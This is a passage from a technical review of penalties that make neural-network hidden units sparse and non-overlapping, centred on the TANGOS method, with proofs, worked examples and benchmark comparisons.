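| Orthogonality only | 60.5% | 88.6% | 3.65% |
| L1 only | 60.6% | 89.7% | 3.81% |
| Both | 61.2% | 90.9% | 3.60% |

Combining sparsity with orthogonality gave the best result on every task. It also lowered a small language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, from 72.3 to 71.1. On CIFAR-10, however, the combination beat orthogonality alone by only five images in 10,000, so adding sparsity made almost no difference.

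### More units than inputs

With nine features, at most nine units can have mutually orthogonal attributions. A tenth unit must overlap with at least one of the others, and the form of the penalty determines how the overlap is distributed among the units. The figures below come from a calculation, not an experiment.

In nine dimensions, the overlap among ten vectors can be spread evenly, as it is among the lines from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its four corners. Every pair of the ten vectors then has a cosine of −1/9. Alternatively, nine of the vectors can be orthogonal and the tenth an exact copy of one of them.

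| Ten units over nine inputs | Sum of absolute cosines (45 pairs) | Sum of squared cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap spread evenly | 45 × 1/9 = 5 | 45 × 1/81 ≈ 0.56 |
| One exact duplicate | 1 | 1 |

A penalty on the mean absolute cosine is thus five times lower for the arrangement with a duplicate. Xu and Xu (2019), in *The minimizers of the p-frame potential*, prove that no other arrangement does as well. The proof is short. Ten unit-length vectors u₁, …, u₁₀ in nine dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers y₁, …, y₁₀, whose squares add up to 1, with Σⱼ yⱼuⱼ = 0. Taking the inner product of this sum with yᵢuᵢ gives

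yᵢ² = −Σ_{j≠i} yᵢyⱼ cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

Adding up these equations for all ten values of i gives 1 on the left, and therefore

1 ≤ 2 · Σ_{i<j} |yᵢyⱼ| · |cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)|

Since yᵢ² + yⱼ² is at most 1, |yᵢyⱼ| is at most ½, so the sum of the absolute cosines is at least 1. It equals 1 only if one pair is parallel and all other pairs are orthogonal.

Squaring the cosines reverses the preference because it makes small overlaps count for much less. Xu and Xu also cover powers between 1 and 2. For nine inputs, a duplicate is best for any power below about 1.58, and an even spread is best for any power above about 1.89.

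When there are more units than dimensions, minimising overlap can produce duplicates. Glazyrin and Park (2019), in *Repeated minimizers of p-frame energies*, prove that fifteen vectors in nine dimensions minimise the sum of absolute cosines when six of them repeat others. *Minimization of the Probabilistic p-frame Potential* (2011) treats very large numbers of vectors as a distribution over directions. It proves that when the absolute cosines are raised to any power below 2, the distributions that minimise overlap lie entirely on one set of orthogonal axes, so many vectors share a few directions.

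Hidden layers often have more units than the data have features, so this limit matters for penalties such as that of Jeffares and colleagues, which pushes the attributions of different hidden units towards orthogonality. But the theorems describe only the penalty, and the prediction loss may be lower with another arrangement. Gradient descent may also fail to find the minimum. Inactive ReLU units loosen the limit because their attributions are zero. Twenty units over nine features can avoid overlap if no more than nine are active on any one example.

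A unit can be useful even if its attributions are identical to another unit's. For example, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − 1) have the same attribution whenever both are active, but a network needs both to represent a function of x₁ whose slope changes at 0 and again at 1.

Allowing negative cosines also makes room for more vectors. *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (Rodríguez et al., 2016) penalises each pair of weight vectors by log(1 + e^{10(cos − 1)}), which is 0.69 for parallel vectors and nearly zero for orthogonal or opposed ones. The even arrangement of ten vectors then incurs almost no penalty, and nine dimensions have room for eighteen vectors without a positive cosine, namely each axis and its negative. On MNIST, this penalty gave a lower error than penalising cosines of both signs. However, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) count as separate units although both depend on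 x₁, so the method does not ensure that units use disjoint features.

### Penalties on weights

Most researchers who penalise overlapping weights want stable training and better accuracy, not readable units. The standard penalty, soft orthogonality, is

‖WᵀW − I‖²

where each column of W holds one unit's incoming weights and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It adds up the squared inner products between different units and the squared amounts by which each unit's squared length differs from 1. Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, point out that it cannot reach zero when units outnumber inputs. For ten units over nine inputs its lowest value is 1. An even spread attains that value, but so do a pair of shortened duplicates and a single unit whose weights are all zero. The penalty therefore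 gives training no reason to choose the even spread.

Bansal and colleagues compared several variants on image classifiers. The best one, which penalises only the largest deviation from orthogonality in any direction, reduced the error of a wide residual network from 20.50% to 18.19% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. This is the largest gain they report, but it probably overstates the benefit, because Rodríguez and colleagues cite an error of 18.85% for a network of the same depth and width without any such penalty. Their own penalty reduced that error to 18.56%.

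Bansal and colleagues also found that the penalty helped most early in training and sometimes did slight harm near the end. They therefore weakened it in stages and switched it off after 120 epochs, although training generally ran for 200 or more. This suggests that much of the gain comes from smoother optimisation rather than from units staying distinct.

In *Towards Better Orthogonality Regularization with Disentangled Norm in Training Deep CNNs*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether stricter orthogonality is better. Their strict penalty treats the cosines between weight vectors separately from the vectors' lengths, and it brought weights closer to orthogonality than earlier methods. The relaxed version exempts the most strongly correlated pairs, even in layers with enough inputs for all units to be orthogonal. Averaged over three runs, the relaxed version had the highest accuracy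 in all seven networks, while the strict version was slightly less accurate than no penalty in the three narrowest. Most of these differences are under one percentage point, but leaving some redundancy in place consistently gave better accuracy.

### Penalties on activations

DeCov, the best-known activation penalty, comes from Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*. For each batch of training examples, it computes the covariance Cᵢₖ between the activations of every two units in a layer and adds to the loss

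½ · Σ_{i≠k} Cᵢₖ²

The penalty excludes each unit's own variance, so units can still respond strongly. It detects only linear redundancy, so it would miss the pair x and x².

Cogswell and colleagues tested DeCov on data with a misleading correlation. They put two MNIST digits side by side and trained a network to name both. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9. In the test images, the digits were unrelated. Accuracy on the right digit was 96.75% with neither DeCov nor dropout, 97.39% with dropout and 97.99% with DeCov. DeCov's advantage over dropout was 0.6 points for the right digit and 0.3 for the left, which the bias affected less. This is modest evidence that decorrelating units makes a network rely less on accidental correlations, and the test was designed to suit the penalty.

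Results on ordinary images varied. On CIFAR-10, DeCov raised accuracy from 75.2% to 79.7%, while dropout reached 77.5%. On CIFAR-100, dropout reached 43.6%, DeCov 40.3%, and the two together 45.1%. On ImageNet, dropout usually beat DeCov in the older of the two networks tested. Adding DeCov to networks already trained with dropout did not improve them.

Covariance has the same scale problem as the L1 norm, because a network can lower it by shrinking all its activations. Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2023), in *WLD-Reg*, replace covariance with a similarity based on the difference between two units' outputs, averaged over examples:

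sᵢₖ = average of exp(−γ · (hᵢ − hₖ)²)

This creates the opposite loophole, because enlarging all activations also enlarges the differences between them. A second penalty on large activations closes it. The similarity measure can still miss redundancy. With γ = 10, a unit whose output is always 1 higher than another's has a similarity of only 0.00005 to it, although either output determines the other exactly.

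Laakom and colleagues add up these similarities in one version and use the determinant of the similarity matrix in another. They compared both versions with DeCov and several penalties on weights. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that two sizes of residual network misclassified.

| Penalty | Acts on | ResNet-50 error | ResNet-101 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.84 | 22.33 |
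| Rodríguez and colleagues | Weights | 24.23 | 23.10 |
| DeCov | Activations | 23.62 | 22.31 |
| Laakom and colleagues, sum | Activations | 23.24 | 22.14 |
| Laakom and colleagues, determinant | Activations | 23.34 | 21.87 |

Laakom and colleagues argue that non-linear functions can turn diverse weights into similar activations, and the results fit that explanation. But they used the same penalty strength for every method on ImageNet, which may be unfair to methods that need a different one. With the sum, the gap between training and test error in ResNet-50 fell from 2.87 to 1.15 points, but test accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Most of the reduction in the gap therefore comes from a worse fit to the training data.

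Weight penalties need no data, which reduces computation. Rodríguez and colleagues calculated that their penalty takes about a millionth as many operations as DeCov in a 110-layer network. The difference matters less if the penalty covers only one layer. Laakom and colleagues applied theirs to the last hidden layer, and training took less than 0.5% longer.

### Inputs that vary together

When input features are correlated, disjoint attributions don't guarantee distinct units. Hospital records, for instance, often contain several measurements of nearly the same thing. A network can reduce attribution overlap to zero by giving each unit a different measurement, while the units' activations remain almost identical. Two of the word patterns that Xie and colleagues learned may be an example. One consists of "crime" and "guns", the other of "weapons" and "citizens". They share no words, but posts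 about gun control could well contain all four.

Sparsity makes the problem worse, because the choice between near-copies is almost arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier with an L1 penalty to predict whether answers from a language model, Gemma 3 4B, were false. The classifier's inputs were the 348,160 units in certain layers of the model. Over three sets of questions, it selected 22 units in total, 19 of which had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some unit that it had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled training data gave an average overlap between two selections of 0.45 to 0.69, on the measure that Xie and colleagues used. A classifier with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated inputs, gave its largest weights to mostly different units.

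The classifier still predicted well on two of the three sets, so a sparse selection can be useful without being the only possible one. The same is true for ordinary input features. If a unit's attributions single out one blood test, a closely related test may still be relevant. Checking the correlation between units' activations and retraining from several random starting points would show whether the division of features between units is meaningful.

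### When redundancy is useful

Suppose two features measure the same quantity with independent errors of equal variance. Their average has half the error variance of either one. A network with disjoint units can keep this benefit by averaging the units in the next layer, but it loses the benefit if a sparsity penalty removes one of the features from the network. Exact copies of a unit help when one of them fails, but they don't reduce the effect of input errors because every copy receives the same errors.

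Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, measured this kind of protection. They trained networks with 200 hidden units on MNIST, with an L1 penalty on the weights, an L2 penalty or neither, and estimated how much each unit contributed to accuracy by switching off many different combinations of units. Removing the 40 units that contributed most reduced accuracy to chance in the penalised networks, but only to about 50% in the unpenalised ones. Removing the other 160 units instead did not affect the penalised networks.

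The penalties had thus concentrated the computation in a few units, but those units were not specialised. Under the L1 penalty in particular, the most heavily used units contributed to recognising several different digits. A weight penalty can therefore remove redundancy without giving each unit a distinct function.

Dixit and colleagues found spare capacity in a much larger system too. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model from 2023, contains 256 sub-networks called experts. Removing the 70 that contributed least to arithmetic lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14%, about as much as removing a single important one. This robustness matters mostly to engineers who remove parts of a network to make it smaller or to change what it does, because a network running in software rarely loses parts by accident.

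## TANGOS: one penalty for sparse and non-overlapping hidden units

Xie and colleagues combined sparsity with orthogonality in a network's weights. In 2023 Jeffares and colleagues applied both to the attributions of hidden units. Their method, TANGOS (Tabular Neural Gradient Orthogonalization and Specialization), adds two terms to the training loss. The specialization term penalises the size of each unit's attributions, and the orthogonalization term penalises overlap between the attributions of different units.

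TANGOS is meant for tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of patients with one column per measurement. Convolutional networks connect each unit to a small patch of an image because neighbouring pixels are related. The columns of a table have no such spatial order, so designers usually connect every unit to every column. Jeffares and colleagues wanted training to find a few relevant columns for each unit. They compare this to the visual system, where neurons respond to particular features in one part of the field of view. They hypothesised that networks with specialised units would predict better on new data.

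### The two terms

Let a hidden layer have m units, and let aᵢ(x) be unit i's row of the Jacobian on example x. For a batch of B examples, the specialization term is the average L1 norm of these rows:

L_spec = (1 / Bm) · Σₓ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ(x)‖₁

The orthogonalization term is the average absolute cosine over all C = m(m − 1)/2 pairs of units:

L_orth = (1 / BC) · Σₓ Σ_{i<k} |cos(aᵢ(x), aₖ(x))|

Training then minimises

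prediction loss + λ₁ · L_spec + λ₂ · L_orth

L_orth lies between 0 and 1, while L_spec has no upper limit and tends to grow with the number of features. Jeffares and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 for λ₁ and 0.1 and 1 for λ₂, and kept the combination with the lowest error on held-out data. They used partial derivatives as attributions, but the formulas work with any differentiable attribution. Because L_orth uses an absolute value, it counts two units with exactly opposite attributions as fully overlapping.

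The orthogonalization term compares units on one example at a time. In the second hidden layer or later, unit 1 could depend on age for one patient and on blood pressure for another, while unit 2 does the reverse. The overlap would be zero for both patients, even though the two units depend on the same features over the whole dataset. A low L_orth therefore does not mean that each unit has its own fixed set of features.

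### One training step

Each training step starts with a random batch of examples. The algorithm computes the predictions and their loss, then computes the Jacobian of the chosen hidden layer for every example and uses it to calculate the two penalty terms. It adds these terms to the loss and takes an ordinary gradient descent step on the total. (The printed algorithm adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which is clearly a slip.) The penalty is not used after training, so prediction takes the same amount of computation as in any other network of that size.

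If two active ReLU units in the first layer have weights (2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2), their attributions equal those weights. Both vectors have an L1 norm of 5, so L_spec is 5. Both have a Euclidean length of 3, and their inner product is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, so L_orth is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The derivative of L_spec with respect to each positive attribution is ½, because the term averages over two units. For a positive cosine between vectors a and b, the derivative with respect to a is

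(b/‖b‖ − cos(a, b) · a/‖a‖) / ‖a‖

For unit 1 this gives (−0.09, 0.02, 0.12). The table shows one step with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and no prediction loss. To make the changes easy to see, the learning rate is 1, a hundred times the largest that Jeffares and colleagues used.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 before | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Change from specialization | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Change from orthogonalization | +0.09 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
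| Unit 1 after | 1.59 | 1.48 | 0.38 |
| Unit 2 before | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Change from specialization | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Change from orthogonalization | −0.12 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| Unit 2 after | 0.38 | 1.48 | 1.59 |

L_spec falls from 5 to 3.44 and L_orth from 0.89 to 0.70. The specialization term shrinks every attribution by the same amount, so the smallest ones reach zero first. The orthogonalization term moves unit 1 towards x₁ and unit 2 towards x₃. Its gradient is perpendicular to each unit's attribution vector, so a small step rotates the vector and barely changes its length.

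Both terms lower the attribution to x₂ in both units. If we repeated the step many times without a prediction loss, neither unit would depend on x₂, the feature they share. When x₂ is useful, only the prediction loss keeps the network using it.

### Sampling pairs of units

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of units, from 4,950 in a layer of 100 units to 499,500 in a layer of 1,000. Jeffares and colleagues therefore average the absolute cosine over 50 pairs drawn at random at each step. If every pair is equally likely to be drawn, the expected value of this average is the full L_orth, and the errors largely cancel over many steps. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many pairs are drawn and hardly at all on the size of the layer. If the absolute cosines had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, the average would typically be off by about 0.04 in either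 layer.

Jeffares and colleagues measured running time on a dataset of 779 chemicals with 45 features, where the task is to predict how strongly each chemical accumulates in living things. The time per epoch (one pass through the training data) grew linearly with the number of sampled pairs of hidden units, while the error hardly improved, so they recommend a small sample. With 50 sampled pairs, enlarging the layer to about 1,000 units increased the running time by less than 10%. This result compares TANGOS networks of different sizes, so it does not show how much slower TANGOS is than ordinary training.

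Sampling also doesn't reduce the time or memory needed to compute the Jacobian. Jeffares and colleagues give the time as constant, which assumes that the hardware can process all the units in parallel. Memory use is proportional to the number of units times the number of features. With 1,000 units and 45 features, the Jacobian has 45,000 entries per example. With the same 1,000 units and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it would have about 150 million, so the method as it stands suits tabular data much better than large images.

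### Other regularisers increase overlap

Jeffares and colleagues tested whether ordinary regularisers already make units sparse and distinct, which would make TANGOS unnecessary. They used data from 25 weather stations in South Korea, where the task is to predict the next day's highest temperature. They trained one network without a regulariser, one with an L2 penalty on the weights, one with dropout and one with TANGOS. They then measured L_spec and L_orth in the last hidden layer on test data.

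TANGOS lowered the overlap between units, while the L2 penalty and dropout both raised it above the level of the unregularised network. TANGOS also had the lowest test error of the four. Its low L_orth is expected, since the network was trained for it, but the effect usefully carries over to new examples. The increase in overlap under L2 and dropout, two standard regularisers, is more informative.

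Jeffares and colleagues attribute the dropout result to the redundancy that dropout encourages, which leads several units to use the same informative features.

They do not derive the L2 result, but a short calculation shows why one would expect it in a network without non-linear functions. Let unit i have incoming weights wᵢ and a single outgoing weight vᵢ. The output is then a weighted sum of the features with weights u = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, and

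‖u‖ ≤ Σᵢ |vᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖ ≤ ½ · Σᵢ (vᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²)

The sum on the right is the L2 penalty, so the penalty is at least 2‖u‖. It can equal 2‖u‖ only if every vᵢwᵢ points in the same direction as u. The penalty for computing a given output is therefore smallest when all the units in use are parallel, with an absolute cosine of 1 between any two. A non-linear task needs units that differ, so the effect should be weaker in real networks.

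The L2 penalty achieved about the same L_spec as TANGOS. Jeffares and colleagues conclude that the units trained with L2 were about as sparse but all relied on the same weighted subset of features. The cosines support the conclusion about overlap, but the conclusion about sparsity does not follow from L_spec, which is an L1 norm that an L2 penalty lowers by making the weights smaller. A measure that ignores scale, such as the Gini coefficient, would have shown whether the units were equally sparse. The paper's numerical measurements of overlap come only from this dataset.

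### Each term on its own

Jeffares and colleagues also trained networks with only one of the two terms on six small datasets. The table gives the test error, measured by negative log-likelihood for the first three datasets and mean squared error for the others. Negative log-likelihood is high when a classifier gives the correct class a low probability.

| Dataset | No penalty | Specialization only | Orthogonalization only | Both |
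|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Credit approval | 0.463 | 0.447 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| Hepatitis C | 0.332 | 0.384 | 0.207 | 0.219 |
| Chemical accumulation | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.269 | 0.247 |
| Boston house prices | 0.198 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.183 |
| Wine quality | 0.673 | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.638 |

The joint penalty gave the lowest error on five datasets, and orthogonalization alone was best on hepatitis C. Specialization alone was worse than no penalty on breast cancer and hepatitis C. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that specialization alone can push units towards the same features, while orthogonalization alone may spread units over features irrelevant to the task. If so, each term reduces the problem caused by using the other alone.

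The figures suggest that orthogonalization contributes more than specialization. Orthogonalization alone beat specialization alone on every dataset except Boston house prices. On the three datasets where the joint penalty helped most, orthogonalization alone achieved 94% (credit approval), 110% (hepatitis C) and 75% (chemical accumulation) of the joint penalty's improvement. When Jeffares and colleagues retrained the full method ten times, its error varied by about 0.009 on chemical accumulation and 0.008 on wine quality. Only on these two datasets does the joint penalty's advantage over orthogonalization alone clearly exceed the variation between runs. They also tuned the joint penalty over six combinations of settings, compared with three for specialization alone and two for orthogonalization alone.

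The term that reduces overlap seems to account for most of the gain in accuracy. The experiment measured only prediction error, so it does not show how sparse the units became under each term.

### Shrinking attributions without changing the network

The specialization term has a weakness that may help to explain its poor results. For any positive number c,

ReLU(c·w·x + c·b) = c · ReLU(w·x + b)

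If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a factor c between 0 and 1 and divide its outgoing weights by c, the two changes cancel in the next layer, so the network computes the same function. This multiplies all the unit's attributions by c, which reduces their L1 norm by the same factor but leaves their cosine similarities with other units' attributions unchanged.

For example, a unit with incoming weights (2, 1, −1) and an outgoing weight of 3 has attributions with an L1 norm of 4 when it is active. With c = 0.1, the incoming weights become (0.2, 0.1, −0.1), the outgoing weight becomes 30, and the norm falls to 0.4. The unit still depends on the same three features in the same proportions. Shrinking c for every unit brings L_spec as close to zero as we like. Strictly speaking, the total loss therefore has no minimum as long as L_spec is positive, and the specialization term does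 not affect which functions are best.

Gradient descent moves in this direction without any special search. For one unit, let D = ‖w‖² + b² − ‖v‖², where v is the list of its outgoing weights. Neither the prediction loss nor the cosines change under the rescaling, and one can show that their gradients therefore leave D constant when the steps are very small. The specialization term acts on the incoming weights alone. With a learning rate of η, each step lowers D by about

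2ηλ₁s / m

where s is the unit's average L1 norm over the batch. In a layer of ten such units that are always active, with λ₁ = 10 and η = 0.001, this comes to 0.008 per step. The squared length of the incoming weights is only 6, so the drift becomes substantial within a thousand steps.

The specialization term can still help because it shrinks large and small attributions by equal amounts, so some may reach zero before the rescaling has gone far. Jeffares and colleagues also limited the rescaling by stopping training when the error on held-out data had not improved for 30 epochs. But they describe specialization as a few features accounting for most of a unit's attribution, and a fall in L_spec does not show that this has happened.

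One remedy is to penalise the outgoing weights too. Suppose that the unit's share of the specialization term is λs and that we add μ‖v‖² to the loss. After rescaling by c, the two penalties add up to

λcs + μ‖v‖² / c²

The second part grows without limit as c approaches zero, so very small values of c no longer pay. For the unit above, with s = 4, v = 3, λ = 1 and μ = 0.01:

| c | Specialization | Outgoing weight | Total |
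|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.09 | 4.09 |
| 0.36 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 2.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c³ = 2μ‖v‖² / (λs). Putting this back into the sum gives the lowest total that rescaling can reach:

(3/2) · (2μ)^{1/3} · (λs‖v‖)^{2/3}

The total now depends on the product s‖v‖, which rescaling cannot change, so training can lower the total further only by changing what the network computes. For a unit with one outgoing weight, this product is the L1 norm of the attributions that reach the output through that unit. Because of the power ⅔, splitting one unit's effect equally between two units raises the penalty by 26%, so the combination also favours networks with fewer active units.

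An L2 penalty on all the weights also closes the loophole. Jeffares and colleagues paired TANGOS with one in a second set of experiments, but they ran TANGOS without a weight penalty in their main comparison. An L2 penalty on the incoming weights encourages parallel units, so it works against the orthogonalization term.

The other remedy is to replace the L1 norm with a measure that ignores scale, such as the Gini coefficient or the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, so that rescaling a unit no longer lowers the penalty. Jeffares and colleagues note that any function of the attributions could serve as a penalty, but tested only the L1 norm. However, a ratio's gradient grows as the attributions shrink, and the ratio is undefined when they are all zero.

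### Units that never fire

A dead ReLU unit, one that is inactive on every example, has zero attributions everywhere. Its L1 norm is zero and it overlaps with no other unit, so it adds nothing to either penalty term, but it also contributes nothing to the network. It receives no gradient, so it usually stays dead.

L_spec and L_orth are averages that include dead units, so both can fall even when the remaining units are no sparser and overlap as much as before. Suppose ten units all overlap with an absolute cosine of 0.5, and five of them die. Only 10 of the 45 pairs still consist of two active units, so L_orth falls from 0.5 to 0.11. L_spec halves if the units had equal norms. Averaging over pairs of active units and reporting the number of dead units would avoid this problem. Jeffares and colleagues do not report how many of their units were inactive.

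The penalty can push units into this state indirectly, by shrinking their incoming weights while leaving the bias alone. In a ReLU network, changing a bias does not affect the attributions unless it switches a unit on or off, so the penalty has no gradient with respect to the bias. For example, the unit ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5) is active whenever x₁ exceeds 0.25. If the weight shrinks to 0.1 and the bias stays at −0.5, the unit is active only when x₁ exceeds 5, which almost never happens with a standardised feature. The prediction loss counteracts this only if the unit is useful.

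The published formula gives no value for dead units, because the cosine of a zero vector is 0 divided by 0, so an implementation has to define one. DeepTab, a library of neural networks for tabular data, has its own version of TANGOS that uses PyTorch's *CosineSimilarity*. This function replaces the denominator with a small number ε when the denominator is smaller than ε. A zero vector then has a cosine of 0 with every other vector, so dead units count as orthogonal to all other units.

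The same safeguard slightly extends the rescaling loophole. DeepTab sets ε to 0.000001. If two parallel units both have attributions of length 0.0001, the product of the lengths is 0.00000001, and the formula gives a cosine of 0.01 instead of the true value, 1. A formula on another page of the PyTorch documentation applies ε to each length separately, so the effect begins only at much smaller attributions. Under either formula, extreme shrinking eventually lowers both terms of the penalty.

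### Later versions and related penalties

Jeffares and colleagues released their code with a short function that adds the penalty to an existing training routine. DeepTab also has a version of TANGOS, which its documentation labels experimental. The documentation recommends TANGOS for research on regularisation and on what hidden units do, and plainer networks when training needs to be fast. It also warns that calculating the Jacobian can greatly increase the computation needed for training.

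One version of the DeepTab code scales both penalties differently from the published formulas, so the same values of λ₁ and λ₂ have different effects. It divides the specialization term by an extra factor, the number of features. With 45 features, the default λ₁ of 0.5 therefore corresponds to about 0.01 in the published formula. The code also sets the number of sampled pairs to a fraction of the batch size and then divides the sum of the cosines by too small a number, which makes the orthogonalization term equal to the mean absolute cosine multiplied by the batch size. With 128 examples per batch, the default λ₂ of 0.1 acts like 12.8. This version puts far more weight on orthogonality relative to sparsity than the settings that Jeffares and colleagues tried, so its results are weak evidence about the published method.

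*Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) applies the penalty to concepts that a network learns for a checklist, and measures overlap with the inner product instead of the cosine. The inner product shrinks along with the attributions, so smaller attributions lower both the sparsity and overlap terms.

*On the Effects of Irrelevant Variables in Treatment Effect Estimation* (2024) uses a related penalty to separate four sub-networks instead of individual units. For each sub-network, it multiplies the weight matrices of all the layers together, takes absolute values and averages them into one number per feature. The penalty is the sum of the inner products between the resulting vectors for all six pairs of sub-networks. Since no entry is negative, the penalty is zero only if no two sub-networks share a feature. The cosine in TANGOS can be zero even when two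 units share features, because positive and negative products can cancel. The 2024 penalty also needs no Jacobian, but multiplying the weight matrices ignores the non-linear functions between the layers, so the result only roughly indicates which features a sub-network depends on.

Two of the researchers behind TANGOS have since used attributions to select features rather than to regularise hidden units. In *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*, Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with few connections, repeatedly removing some and adding the same number elsewhere. They ranked each feature by its average absolute attribution, summed over the output units and over the course of training, then trained a separate classifier on only the top-ranked features. The classifier was more accurate with features from a sparse network than from a fully connected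 one on 11 of 18 datasets. Fully connected networks did better on high-dimensional biological data and on an artificial dataset with many noisy features. The method does not penalise attributions, so it does not test TANGOS, but the results suggest that attributions can identify useful features.

The use of neural networks for tables has also changed since 2023. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes general models that, once trained, make predictions on a new table without further training. Someone who uses such a model without training it further has no training loss to add a penalty to. The paper also reports that models trained on a single dataset still perform better when the dataset is large. A penalty such as TANGOS can still be used to train those models.

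## What separate units can compute, and when they match the causes behind the data

TANGOS penalises overlap on one example at a time, so it can leave units that depend on the same features over the whole dataset. If each unit depends on its own separate features across all examples, the network cannot compute some simple functions, such as the product of two features. Even units separated in this way need not correspond to separate causes of the data.

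### Local and global dependence

Consider a unit that outputs the larger of two features, max(x₁, x₂). While x₁ is larger, a small change to x₂ has no effect, so the unit's attributions are (1, 0). While x₂ is larger they are (0, 1). Except at exact ties, the unit depends locally on one feature. Globally it depends on both, since nobody could work out its output from x₁ alone. A ReLU network can compute this function in its second layer, because

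max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Now suppose that a second unit outputs the smaller of the two features.

| Input | max(x₁, x₂) | Its attributions | min(x₁, x₂) | Its attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 3) | 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) |

On both inputs, the max and min units' attributions each have an L1 norm of 1, and the cosine between them is 0. Two units that copy x₁ and x₂ would have the same norms and cosine, so the two terms of Jeffares and colleagues have the same values for both layers. But unlike the copying units, max and min give the same outputs for (3, 1) and (1, 3), so later layers cannot recover which feature had which value.

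Averaging the absolute attributions over many examples shows whether units switch between features. If each feature is larger in half of the examples, both units have average attributions of (½, ½), which overlap completely. Units in the first layer cannot switch, because their attributions are their weights multiplied by the slope of the activation function. The proportions between features are therefore the same on every example where the slope is not zero.

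The switch between features also requires a kink, a point where the derivatives are not continuous. If a function f of two features has continuous derivatives, and at most one of them is non-zero at any input, then f depends on at most one feature. To see why, assume ∂f/∂x₁ is non-zero at some input. f does not respond to x₂ there, so changing x₂ leaves ∂f/∂x₁ the same, and it stays non-zero along the whole line in the x₂ direction. Similarly, if ∂f/∂x₂ were non-zero at some other input, it would stay non-zero along a whole line in the x₁ direction. Both derivatives would then be non-zero where the two lines cross, which contradicts the assumption. This result rules out little in practice, because a smooth function can approximate max(x₁, x₂) as closely as we like.

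### The additive limit

Suppose now that the separation is global. Each unit in the last hidden layer depends on its own group of features, no two groups share a feature, and the output is a weighted sum of the units:

f(x) = c + v₁h₁(features in group 1) + v₂h₂(features in group 2) + …

Each hᵢ can be as complicated as we like, but the effect of changing a feature in one group never depends on the values in another group. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) defines an interaction as a joint influence of several variables that is not additive, so this network cannot represent any interaction between groups. For example, if the right dose of a drug depends on kidney function, but dose and kidney function belong to different units, the network cannot learn that dependence from any amount of training data.

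Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, gives an exact test for interactions. For two features, pick two inputs (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), swap their first features, and compute

Q = f(x₁, x₂) − f(y₁, x₂) − f(x₁, y₂) + f(y₁, y₂)

If f is a sum of one-feature functions, every term cancels and Q is zero. Conversely, suppose that Q is always zero. Holding (y₁, y₂) fixed gives

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, y₂) + f(y₁, x₂) − f(y₁, y₂)

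which is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. For max(x₁, x₂) and the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), Q is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the test finds the interaction. Second derivatives would miss it. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so its mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero almost everywhere, and its interactions are all in the kinks between the pieces.

The product x₁x₂ is the worst case for an additive model. Let the two features be independent with mean zero, and let g₁ be any function of x₁. Then

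E[x₁x₂ · g₁(x₁)] = E[x₂] · E[x₁ · g₁(x₁)] = 0

and the same holds for any function g₂ of x₂. The product is therefore uncorrelated with every sum g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). The mean squared error of such a sum is the variance of the product plus the average square of the sum itself, so the best choice is to predict zero every time. The best additive model explains none of the variance.

Much depends on the assumption of zero means. If both features have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, then

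x₁x₂ = 4 + 2(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 2) + (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 2)

The two middle terms each have variance 4 and the last has variance 1, so an additive model explains 8/9 of the total variance. If both features are always positive, an additive model can fit the logarithm of their product exactly, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. When two features are nearly copies of each other, their product is nearly a function of one of them.

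The limit also disappears if another hidden layer follows the separated units. Units can copy x₁ and x₂ without losing information, and the next layer can combine them in any way. Local separation does not impose the limit either. The units max(x₁, x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) have zero overlap wherever x₁ ≠ x₂, yet their difference is |x₁ − x₂|, an interaction. A penalty like TANGOS therefore makes a network additive only if it acts on the last hidden layer and the units are separated in the same way across all examples.

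### Additive models and networks that allow some interactions

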